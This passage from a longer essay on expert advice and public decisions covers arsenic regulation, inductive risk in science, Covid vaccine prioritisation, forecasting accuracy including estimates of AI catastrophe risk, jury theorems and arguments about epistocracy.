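To apply the evidence from Taiwanese villages to American tap water, the agency had to estimate how quickly the risk falls as the dose falls. Nobody can observe this directly, because at low doses arsenic causes too few cancers to stand out from all the others. Sunstein quotes a toxicology textbook which reports that models fitting the same evidence can differ 70,000-fold in the response they predict. The agency assumed a straight line, so that halving the dose halves the risk. It acknowledged some evidence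 that the risk falls faster than that, but did not think it knew enough about how arsenic causes cancer to adjust for it.

Two economists, Burnett and Hahn, disputed the straight line in an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation. A rival assessment, *EPA's Arsenic Rule*, estimated that the new limit's costs exceeded its benefits by about $190 million a year, as much as the agency's whole estimate of the costs. The shape of the curve is a factual question, but regulators had to act before anyone could answer it, so they had to choose which shape to assume.

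Timing mattered almost as much. A cancer may appear decades after the exposure that caused it, so cleaner water in 2001 may not prevent a death until 2021. Economists usually *discount* future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive, because money invested now grows. Sunstein and Rowell (2007) calculate that at a rate of 10% a year, saving a life valued at $8 million a century from now justifies spending only $581 today.

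The agency's expert Science Advisory Board recommended discounting in the main analysis. The agency refused because nobody knew how long arsenic cancers take to develop, and put the calculation in a separate test of its assumptions. With a delay of 20 years and a rate of 3%, the benefit from deaths avoided at the limit of 10 falls from $130–182 million to $73–103 million. At 7%, it is $34–48 million, less than a quarter of the cost. The agency preferred 3%, while the White House budget office preferred 7%. The length of the delay is a factual question, but deciding how much a death in twenty years matters compared with one today is at least partly a value judgement.

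Adding up costs and benefits also hides how they are distributed. The average affected household would pay about $32 a year. Large treatment plants are cheaper per customer, so a household in a city of over a million would pay 86 cents, while one on a system serving fewer than a hundred people would pay $327. Sunstein complains that the agency did not say whether poor people would pay the large bills, and his own rough analysis suggested that they would.

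He nevertheless defends cost-benefit analysis, because without it the agency would be guessing and nobody could see which assumptions were in dispute. That seems right, but it means someone still has to make the choices that the analysis records.

### How sure is sure enough

Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. *Inductive risk* is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and how serious the error would be depends on values. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) used this idea to argue that values are part of the scientific method.

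Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is plainly part of their job. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must judge the evidence strong enough, and Rudner held that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should take much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People had often pointed out that scientists also choose their topics and have prejudices, but Rudner thought these arguments weak, because a critic could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that a good scientist tries to suppress prejudice.

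Routine statistics involves the same choice. Researchers who use the common 5% level accept a one-in-twenty chance of declaring an effect when there is none. With a stricter level, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. Rudner quotes a textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

The formula for expected value shows how strong the evidence must be. Suppose a regulator has to call a chemical safe or ban it. Let p be the probability that it is safe, H the harm of wrongly calling it safe, and B the harm of wrongly banning it. Correct decisions do no harm. Calling the chemical safe is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Banning it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected harm is p × B. The regulator should call it safe when

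(1 − p) × H < p × B

which rearranges to

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If wrongly calling the chemical safe is nine times as bad as wrongly banning it, then H = 9B and the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, so the regulator should call it safe only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two toxicologists who both put the probability at 80% could therefore reach opposite verdicts. One would call the chemical safe because she considers a false reassurance three times as bad as a needless ban (a threshold of 75%), while the other would not because he considers it nine times as bad. They would disagree only about how bad each mistake is, which no experiment could settle, even though their dispute would look scientific.

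### Reporting the probability and leaving the verdict to others

In this example, however, the toxicologists could report 80% and let someone else choose the threshold. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should do this, and that accepting hypotheses is not their job. He added that no single verdict could suit everyone who relies on it. For example, a doctor who might give a vaccine to a child and a vet who might give it to a monkey should use different thresholds, even though the chance that the batch is contaminated is the same.

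Rudner had anticipated this argument. He replied that a scientist who concludes that the probability is 80% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 80%, and so has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. This reply is weaker than it seems, because people can be 80% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence, just as they can be cold without first concluding that they are.

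The philosopher Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's critics were partly right, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Advisers have to put their opinions into a form other people can use, and this usually loses some information. Suppose an official scale offers only "likely" and "very likely", and the adviser's opinion lies between them. Rounding up may cause needless expense and rounding down may lead to deaths, so she has a reason to consider which would be worse. A finer scale would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help an adviser whose own opinion is vague.

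The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that inductive risk also arises earlier in research, when scientists gather evidence and reason from it. Defenders of value-free science want to keep moral and political values out of these internal stages, she explains, though they have long accepted that values guide which projects scientists take on, what they may do to human subjects and how people use the results. A scientist who classifies a borderline sample, discards a suspicious reading or picks one model over another could make an error that hurts someone. In Douglas's best-known example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver from a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts doubtful cases as cancer makes the chemical look more dangerous. Any probability calculated from the evidence therefore depends on many such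 choices.

In the arsenic assessment, the estimated risk depended on the assumptions used. The Taiwanese villagers absorbed arsenic from food and cooking water as well as drinking water, so blaming all their cancers on drinking water overstates the water's danger. After correcting for this and using its lower figures for how much water Americans drink, the EPA estimated the cancer risk remaining under the new limit at about 1 in 16,000. Without the correction, and with its higher figures, the estimate was about 1 in 3,300.

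This argument can be taken too far. In *The blurred line between facts and values*, Fabienne Peter finds values even in the statement that she had lunch at midday, because it relies on conventions about telling the time and about what counts as lunch. But a different convention about lunch would not change a policy. It seems more useful to ask whether a different value judgement would change the number given to the minister. The treatment of cooking water meets this test because it helps to change the risk figure by a factor of nearly five.

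The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid these choices by hedging. When two assumptions are doubtful, they can report the result under each, give a range or say only what is possible. A statement that is hedged enough is as safe to assert as "the Earth is round", which nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error before saying. The EPA did something like this when it reported its estimates with and without the cooking-water correction and declined to say which was best.

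Betz is probably right that experts can keep most of their values out of a report in this way, but the report then gives less guidance. The agency still assumed the straight line when it estimated 21 to 30 deaths. Once Sunstein relaxed more of the assumptions, the range grew to between 0 and 112, which is too wide to help much in setting a limit. No one could hedge every reading of every slide either. Hedging works best for a few large assumptions, such as the shape of the dose curve, which representatives can understand and whose effects experts can show them.

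### Who should be vaccinated second

Experts sometimes weigh values openly. In late 2020 the United States expected to have far fewer Covid-19 vaccine doses than people who wanted them. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of mostly medical and public health specialists, advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive vaccines. Its recommendations guide the states, which make their own decisions. Dooling, McClung and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Interim Recommendation for Allocating Initial Supplies* that on 1 December the committee recommended starting with health workers and residents of care homes. It was much harder to decide who should come next.

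The committee had seen a model of the options in October. *Modeling Strategies for the Initial Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines* (Biggerstaff, 2020) compared three groups that could be vaccinated next after health workers: the roughly 55 million people aged 65 and over, adults with high-risk medical conditions, and essential workers such as police officers and grocery staff. In the model, starting with older people prevented the most deaths. The Hospitalist's *Medical front line, then who?* gives the advantage as about 1 to 11%, depending on the scenario. If another order prevented 10,000 deaths, putting older people first would prevent about 10,100 to 11,100.

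On 23 November the committee considered a framework with three headings: science, implementation and ethics (Dooling, *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*, 2020). Science covered the burden of disease and the vaccine's benefits and harms. Implementation covered whether a plan was feasible and what the target group valued. For ethics the committee had its own published principles, which its chair announced that day (CDC, *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)*, 2020). These were to maximise benefits and minimise harms, promote justice, reduce health inequities and be transparent.

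The model favoured older people, while the committee's ethical principles favoured essential workers, as Physician's Weekly had already reported after the October meeting. Members of racial and ethnic minorities, whom the virus had hit hard, were over-represented among essential workers and under-represented among people over 65. The framework gave priority to essential workers, and Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines* describes a proposal to put them ahead of people aged 65 and over and adults with high-risk conditions.

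In the formula's terms, the modellers supplied the probabilities and the committee supplied the values. Its members knew a great deal about vaccines, but that knowledge does not show how many extra deaths a country should accept for a fairer distribution. The ethical principles listed what mattered but did not rank it or set how much of one thing to give up for another, so members with the same model and principles could have voted either way.

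The case for putting workers first also rested partly on facts. Whether this policy would narrow the gap in deaths between racial groups depended on who was dying. Older people from minorities were also at high risk, so making them wait might have widened the gap. A modeller could have estimated this effect, which an ethicist could not have determined by reflecting on justice.

On 20 December the committee changed the order by splitting both large groups. Healio's *Next phase of vaccinations should include patients over 75, essential workers* (2020) reports that members voted 13 to 1 to put people aged 75 and over in the next phase together with *frontline* essential workers, who were the most exposed. According to the CDC, people aged 65 to 74, younger adults with high-risk conditions and the remaining essential workers came after them.

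This seems to have eased the conflict more than it settled how much fairness should count. CDC modellers found that combining essential workers with people over 75 was among the best options for preventing deaths, along with starting at age 65. Experts are good at finding options like this, partly because they understand both the disease and the objection. But the committee and the states still had to choose. Florida and Texas soon opened vaccination to everyone over 65, and voters could hold their governors responsible for that decision in a way they could not with the committee.

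In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, Thomas Mulligan thinks most political disputes are searches for a right answer, because value questions so often involve facts. He imagines a city divided over whether to spend $10 million on its libraries or on a ballet company. The dispute seems to be about taste, but once an alderman suggests choosing whichever option would make the city happier, some residents are right and others are wrong. Mulligan says that people who disagree about almost everything can still agree that they want a just policy.

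He is right that arguments often contain more facts than the people arguing notice. But a shared wish for justice would not have helped the vaccine committee much, because supporters of both orders could claim to be pursuing it. The alderman's suggestion works only if the residents agree to count only happiness, which is a value judgement.

### Finding out what the public values

Matthew Brown (2013) argues in *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics* that if experts cannot keep values out of their work altogether, they could at least use values that the public has endorsed. He follows Douglas in holding that scientists in a democracy should not impose their own values when their judgements affect everyone else's welfare.

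He suggests two remedies. Members of the public can take part in the research by supplying local knowledge, such as how farmers use a fertiliser, and by saying which errors worry them most. Where the research is too technical or too slow for that, scientists should act as the public's representatives. A body such as the National Academy of Sciences could vet them for social responsibility as well as skill, and they would have to state their value choices openly. Stating the choices is worthwhile, but the vetting is less convincing, because the public would have no more say over the academy's choices than it has now.

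Under either remedy, someone has to find out what the public values. Experts could rely on elected politicians, who can set a figure in advance, such as a limit on what the government will pay for a medicine. But politicians often avoid doing so. Congress, for example, told the EPA to weigh lives against costs without saying what a life was worth. The policy scholar Phil Ryan also thinks it naive to treat politicians' preferences as the public's, especially on subjects the public hasn't thought about, according to Carleton University's summary of his book, *Facts, values, and the policy world*.

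In the wage studies behind the $6.1 million figure, economists infer people's values from what they do. Ryan objects that this confuses the results of a market with what a society wants. A man who takes a dangerous job because it is the only one in town may accept very little extra pay, but he does not value his life less than an accountant does. The results also depend on whose wages are studied. Economists have estimated a premium for dangerous work five times as large for working women as for men.

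Surveys are a direct way to ask people, but the answers depend on what people know and what the question leaves out. When the incoming Bush administration suspended the arsenic rule in 2001, 56% of Americans in a national poll opposed the suspension and 34% supported it. Sunstein attributes the outcry to "intuitive toxicology", simple beliefs about danger, such as that a substance which causes cancer should be banned whatever the dose. The administration let the new limit stand that October. The poll measured opposition to the suspension, but not how much people would pay to avoid a death. Their answers to that question might have depended on whether their household faced a bill of $327 or 86 cents.

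Ryan's own view is more hopeful. He thinks people can examine and defend values just as they do factual beliefs, so a disagreement about values need not end the discussion. If he is right, the best evidence of what the public values would come from people who had seen the figures and heard the arguments. But such discussions take time and only a few people can join them, and those who do may end up thinking differently from the rest of the public.

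Experts can still help representatives who have not settled on a value for a life by working out what value each decision would imply. On the EPA's estimates, tightening the arsenic limit from 20 to 10 micrograms per litre costs an extra $114 million a year and prevents 11 to 19 more deaths. If non-fatal cancers keep their official value, this is worth doing when a life is worth more than $5.6 million on the high estimate of deaths avoided, or $9.8 million on the low one. Going from 10 to 5 is worth doing only if a life is worth at least $9.3 million on the high estimate, or about $30 million on the low one. These figures still assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose, so experts would need to recalculate them for other curves. A member of Congress who could not say what a life is worth might still be able to say whether $30 million is too much to spend on saving one, and defend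 the answer to voters.

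## How well experts answer factual questions that are not settled

The arsenic estimates depended on a dose curve that nobody could check. The rule *facts to experts* assumes that experts know the facts or can find them out. That assumption is much safer for some questions than for others, even when the questions are about the same machine.

### Four questions about a nuclear reactor

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), took many of his examples from nuclear reactors. He ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American centre of reactor research. His examples cover four situations that an expert panel may face:

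- *Settled knowledge.* If every safety rod in a boiling water reactor fails just as the turbine trips, there will be a catastrophe unless some other safeguard works. All the experts agree about this.
- *Measurable uncertainty.* Nobody knows whether a particular transistor will fail this year, but engineers have tested many of them and know roughly what share will.
- *Disagreement among experts.* Small-scale experiments at Idaho Falls had cast doubt on the emergency system that cools a reactor's core, and other specialists disputed the experiments. More experiments could settle the matter, but licensing boards might have to decide first.
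- *Questions beyond any feasible test.* All the specialists thought it very unlikely that every safety rod would fail at once. Some thought it too unlikely to consider and others did not, and no practical experiment could show who was right.

A panel should answer the question about the rods and the turbine outright, and give a failure rate for the transistors. It should report both opinions on emergency cooling and say what experiment would show which is right. If a minister asks whether all the rods could fail together, the panel should say that the chance is small but nobody can measure it.

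### Eight billion mice

Weinberg called a question *trans-scientific* if people can state it in scientific terms but science cannot in practice answer it. His main example was low-dose radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays, or about 30,000 millirems, double the mutation rate in mice. At the time, American regulators allowed members of the public about 150 millirems a year, or 1/200 of that dose. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. Weinberg reported that detecting this rise at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. At the 60% level, which few scientists would accept, it would still take 195 million.

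The numbers are so large because random variation between mice hides a small effect. As a rough rule, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many animals. Weinberg noted that raising the dose thirtyfold, to what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years, would cut the number to about 10 million mice, close to the 900-fold reduction the rule predicts. Even then, someone would have to infer the effect on people from the effect on mice. The dispute was still going on decades later, when *Radiobiological Hormesis* (2000) examined the debate over whether very small doses might do some good.

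Rare accidents raise a similar problem. Engineers estimate a reactor's chance of catastrophe by combining the failure rates of its parts, and Weinberg gave 1 in 10 million a year as a typical answer. Testing that figure would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to see, on average, one accident. The calculation also leaves out any kind of failure that nobody has thought of. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with catastrophes at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the observed rate is closer to 1 in 10,000 a year. Chernobyl had an unusually dangerous design, so this record doesn't refute the estimate for other types of reactor. But at Fukushima one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators together, and a calculation that treats each generator's failure as independent would miss that.

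Weinberg thought that scientists' most important duty in debates science could not settle was to say where science ends, and that they were reluctant to do it. In a bitter American argument over low-dose radiation, neither side would admit that the question was unanswerable. He also thought that public pressure had made American reactors safer. Soviet engineers, who faced no such pressure, had built pressurised water reactors without containment shells because they did not believe the kind of accident the shells guard against could plausibly happen. They later added the shells, though Weinberg could not tell how much the American debate had influenced them. The case suggests that outsiders can improve a decision when experts are sure of something they cannot test.

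He expected social scientists to predict less well than physicists, because people differ from one another in ways that hydrogen atoms do not. He thought economics might be an exception.

### Twenty years of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this expectation by asking experts for forecasts and waiting to see what happened. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The project ran for almost twenty years, and Tetlock published the results in 2005. Collins describes the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the experts had doctorates, and they had worked in their field for an average of 12 years. Each question offered three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes.

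Tetlock scored the forecasts in two ways. *Calibration* measures whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Discrimination* measures whether the forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be well calibrated but shows no discrimination.

The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, and far worse than statistical models. Forecasting in their own field made them more confident but hardly more accurate.

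Berkeley undergraduates who answered the same kind of question did much worse than the experts, although people often cite these results as a reason to ignore experts. Collins also reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks Tetlock chose hard questions. Tetlock did not ask easy ones that experts would have got right, such as whether GDP would grow by a million per cent. The study therefore tested experts at the edge of their knowledge. Ministers often want advice on questions this hard, but most of what economists know concerns other questions.

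Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything *hedgehogs*, and those who combined many small and sometimes conflicting ideas *foxes*. Foxes were more accurate, partly because they changed their minds more. When an event surprised them, foxes revised their estimates by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs revised theirs by 19%. However, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because they held opposing ideologies and their most extreme errors cancelled out.

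### Practice, feedback and better forecasters

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find better methods. Five teams answered hundreds of questions about events more than a month but less than a year away, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that IARPA used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

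score = 2 × (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won easily. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the win to finding talented people, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best together, and combining their forecasts with new algorithms. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. The best performers became known as *superforecasters*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stayed accurate over several years, which luck would not explain.

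Every question in the tournament had an answer within a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Some professions get feedback much faster. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, an anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient responds, and an engineer can load a beam until it breaks. Others wait much longer. A change in interest rates may take a year or two to affect inflation, and by then many other things have changed too, which makes its effect hard to isolate. A toxicologist may wait decades for a cancer to appear, and people who forecast human extinction have had no outcomes to learn from.

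Experts can make reliable forecasts even when it takes a long time to find out whether they were right. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead because they have tested the same theory on thousands of earlier observations. Slow feedback is more of a problem when a forecast depends on a theory that has had few such tests.

### The chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters about threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9%. The widest gap was over AI, which specialists gave a 12% chance of causing such a catastrophe and superforecasters about 2%.

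Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of argument, even though participants were offered money for persuading others. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The groups also differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement is unusually concerned with extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

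The short-range questions have since made it possible to check the forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers. Experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's views about long-term risk, so the results do not favour the more worried group.

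In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a new panel of AI experts and superforecasters. By spring 2026 the two groups largely agreed about how fast AI would develop, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts had. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Experience had apparently brought the two groups closer together, which four months of argument had failed to do.

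Estimates of catastrophe are harder to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the new panel's figures:

| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | Over a tenth of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
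| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is slow | Over a tenth of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is rapid | The same | 10% |

The mean in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. The 2026 highlights report only experts' estimates of catastrophe, so they do not show whether superforecasters still disagree with experts. Superforecasters put the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, at 70%, while experts put it at 62%.

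It is also unclear who the experts on existential risk from AI are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Someone who builds language models may have no special insight into whether governments could contain a dangerous one, and a specialist in international security may not know what the next model will be able to do. A minister who consulted only one of these groups would partly determine the answer by choosing which one.

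### Seventy weak judges and one strong one

In the 2022 tournament, the group's median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical member's. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained part of the reason in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his result for a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

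With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.55, this comes to 0.166 + 0.408, or about 57%. The same method gives the accuracy of larger groups:

| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 71 | 80% | 20% |
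| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A majority vote of 71 people who are each right slightly more than half the time can match one expert who is right 80% of the time, which is encouraging for parliaments. But if each person is right slightly less than half the time, perhaps because a common belief about the subject is false, a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong.

The assumption that voters judge independently matters just as much. Suppose that 60% of the time the evidence is good and each voter is right with probability 0.75. The other 40% of the time the evidence is misleading and each voter is right with probability 0.25. Each voter is still right 55% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. But the majority of a large group is nearly always right when the evidence is good and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. A majority of 71 voters is therefore right only about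 60% of the time, and adding millions more voters would not improve that.

A little copying can reduce a crowd's accuracy even more. If each voter copies one opinion leader a tenth of the time and otherwise decides alone, each of the others is right with probability 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 when the leader is wrong. Because this is just under half, a large enough crowd goes wrong whenever the leader does, so it is right only 55% of the time.

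Experts who learned from the same textbooks and use the same model can provide fewer independent judgements than their number suggests. Similarly, members of parliament who follow two party whips are closer to two independent voters than to several hundred. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median could not correct the forecasts of AI progress because most forecasters had made the same mistake.

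Adding members can also make a good panel worse. If an expert who is right 80% of the time joins two colleagues who are each right 55% of the time, their majority decision is right only 70% of the time. All these calculations assume that there is a correct answer, so they apply to pure value questions only if those have correct answers too, which philosophers dispute.

### What to ask a panel

A decision-maker should ask experts for a range and ask what it leaves out. The Welsh estimate of 1 to 15 deaths avoided a year covered doubt about how speed affects deaths, but not doubt about how far drivers would slow down. Asking the question in more than one way also helps. When researchers asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. Experts may be less easily swayed, but if a panel's estimate changes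 a lot with the wording, it is probably unreliable.

Panel members should write down their own estimates before they meet, so that they cannot copy one another. Discussion is still useful because it lets them share evidence, but the chair should report the spread of opinion before and after it. If half the members say 1% and half say 19%, the average of 10% is nobody's estimate. The minister needs to hear why the two halves disagree and whether any study could settle the matter.

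A track record should consist of forecasts written down at the time, because many of Tetlock's experts later remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. It should also be compared with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. A central bank's economists can provide a track record for their inflation forecasts, but nobody can provide one for forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. A good record of forecasting what next year's AI models will do is only weak evidence that someone can forecast such a catastrophe.

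When a panel cannot answer the question, a decision-maker can look for an option that depends less on the answer. The argument over radiation from American reactors eased after engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed. The effects of the permitted dose on people were still unknown, but far fewer people were going to receive it.

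## Whether knowing more gives a right to decide

Nearly everyone would want an engineer's advice before setting the load limit on a bridge. Some philosophers go further and conclude that people who know more should have more political power. A system that gives it to them is an *epistocracy*, from the Greek word for knowledge. It could be rule by a few wise people, or an otherwise ordinary election in which some citizens have extra votes or none.

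### Plato's ship, Mill's extra votes and Brennan's jury

In *The Republic*, Plato imagines a ship whose captain is tall and strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and not much good at navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says that navigation can be taught. They drug the captain and seize the ship. They call the one man who has studied the winds and the stars a useless "star-gazer". Plato compares the philosopher to this man. He adds that people who need a government should go to someone who is able to govern, just as sick people go to a doctor without waiting for the doctor to beg them.

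The comparison between governing and steering a ship is persuasive because the wrong person at the helm can drown everyone on board. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, point out that people accept exams for airline pilots but don't demand them for water-skiers. Pilots are responsible for other people's lives, and in a way voters are too.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill made the milder proposal of giving better-educated people two or more votes each. He wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but expected that most voters would then be manual labourers. He feared that they would know too little about politics and pass laws for the benefit of their own class. Many scholars have read the extra votes as a temporary measure, but Dale Miller argues in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative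 Government* (2015) that Mill meant them to last.

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, considers Mill's scheme the hardest version to answer, partly because it meets Aristotle's objection that even the wisest person usually decides better with help, just as the best student in a class would score higher with help from the next few. Mill's scheme keeps everyone's contribution but gives more weight to the educated.

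The philosopher Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy* (2016), is the most prominent recent defender of epistocracy. He compares voters to a jury. Few people would think a verdict fair if the jurors ignored the evidence and convicted the defendant. Brennan argues that everyone has a right to competent decisions from those with power over them, and that electorates often violate this right. He is therefore willing to make people show some political knowledge before they vote.

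Estlund, in an earlier essay, *Making truth safe for democracy*, divides the case for expert rule into three claims:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. A relatively small number of people know the better answers much better than everyone else does.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.

### Whether political questions have better answers

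One argument against expert rule is that politics contains only preferences, so there is nothing for an expert to know. The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected the idea of an objective social good partly because it could justify "government by the elite, secular or religious". That consequence would be unwelcome, but it isn't evidence that there is no objective social good.

Estlund thinks this defence of democracy requires giving up too much. By moral truth he means only that if sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and few democrats would deny that. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, adds that if no decision were better than any other, it would be hard to explain why people criticise politicians or care which candidate wins.

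Knowledge can rule out bad options without showing which of the others to choose. For example, a pension scheme that runs out of money is worse than one that does not, but several pension ages may be defensible.

### Whether there are moral experts

Some people clearly know more than others about factual questions. Gilley cites a 2015 survey in which 88% of scientists but only 37% of the American public thought genetically modified food safe to eat. But rulers also have to weigh values, and knowing a lot about genes or prices doesn't obviously help with that. Cato Unbound's *Knowing and Ruling* (2006) quotes Estlund's suggestion that his "morally wise mother" might govern better than the economists. The case for expert rule therefore depends on there being moral experts as well as factual ones.

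The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that some people are moral experts. Someone who understands moral concepts, can spot a bad argument and has time to gather the facts should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone with none of these advantages. For example, a philosopher who has spent a year studying whether to allow the sale of kidneys will have met objections that a busy voter has never considered.

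David Archard, another philosopher, disagreed in 2011. He argued that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense moral beliefs, which ordinary people also have. Physicists can overturn common sense about motion, but if a moral theory implied that torturing people for fun was fine, most philosophers would give up the theory. He gave less weight to the usual objection that philosophers disagree with one another. Archard also argued that autonomy requires people to make their own moral judgements, even if philosophers have a slight advantage in making them. Someone who opposes euthanasia only because a professor told her to has not really made her own judgement.

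Singer is probably right that training and time help, at least in catching inconsistencies. Archard's point about common sense suggests the advantage they give is modest. His appeal to autonomy is more convincing for private choices than for public ones, because a legislator who insists on working everything out for himself may make mistakes that harm other people.

Estlund accepts that some people have more moral and political wisdom than others. He thinks this is compatible with human equality, which requires equal regard for everyone's interests but does not imply that everyone is equally wise. If he is right, the case for expert rule depends on whether knowing more gives someone the right to rule.

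### What makes an expert the boss

Estlund calls that step the *expert/boss fallacy*. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Plato's example of the doctor does not justify the step, because a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A patient may refuse even an operation that would save her life. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority has to come from somewhere else.

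Estlund borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that political power needs a justification every reasonable person could accept. He thinks that even if Catholic doctrine were true and the pope knew God's will, it would be wrong to coerce atheists on that basis, because they can reasonably doubt it. People can have a veto even if they are mistaken, though those who believe that their own race should rule have none. For any proposed ruler, some reasonable people will doubt that he or she is wise enough. The ruler's wisdom therefore cannot make the power legitimate, even if it is real and some people can recognise it.

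Mill's proposal is harder to reject on this ground, since most reasonable people agree that education improves political judgement. Estlund replies that educated people may also have something in common that makes their judgement worse. University graduates come disproportionately from certain classes and races, and their shared blind spots could outweigh what they learned. Literacy tests, which kept many black Americans in the South from voting until Congress banned the tests in 1965, show why people worry about this.

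A defender of Mill could propose giving the extra votes to a sample of graduates that matched the population by race, class and sex. Estlund answers that the sample might still contain a higher proportion of sexists than the population, which would be hard to measure, or have some other fault that nobody has thought of. He considers even the suspicion of an unknown fault reasonable enough to block the scheme.

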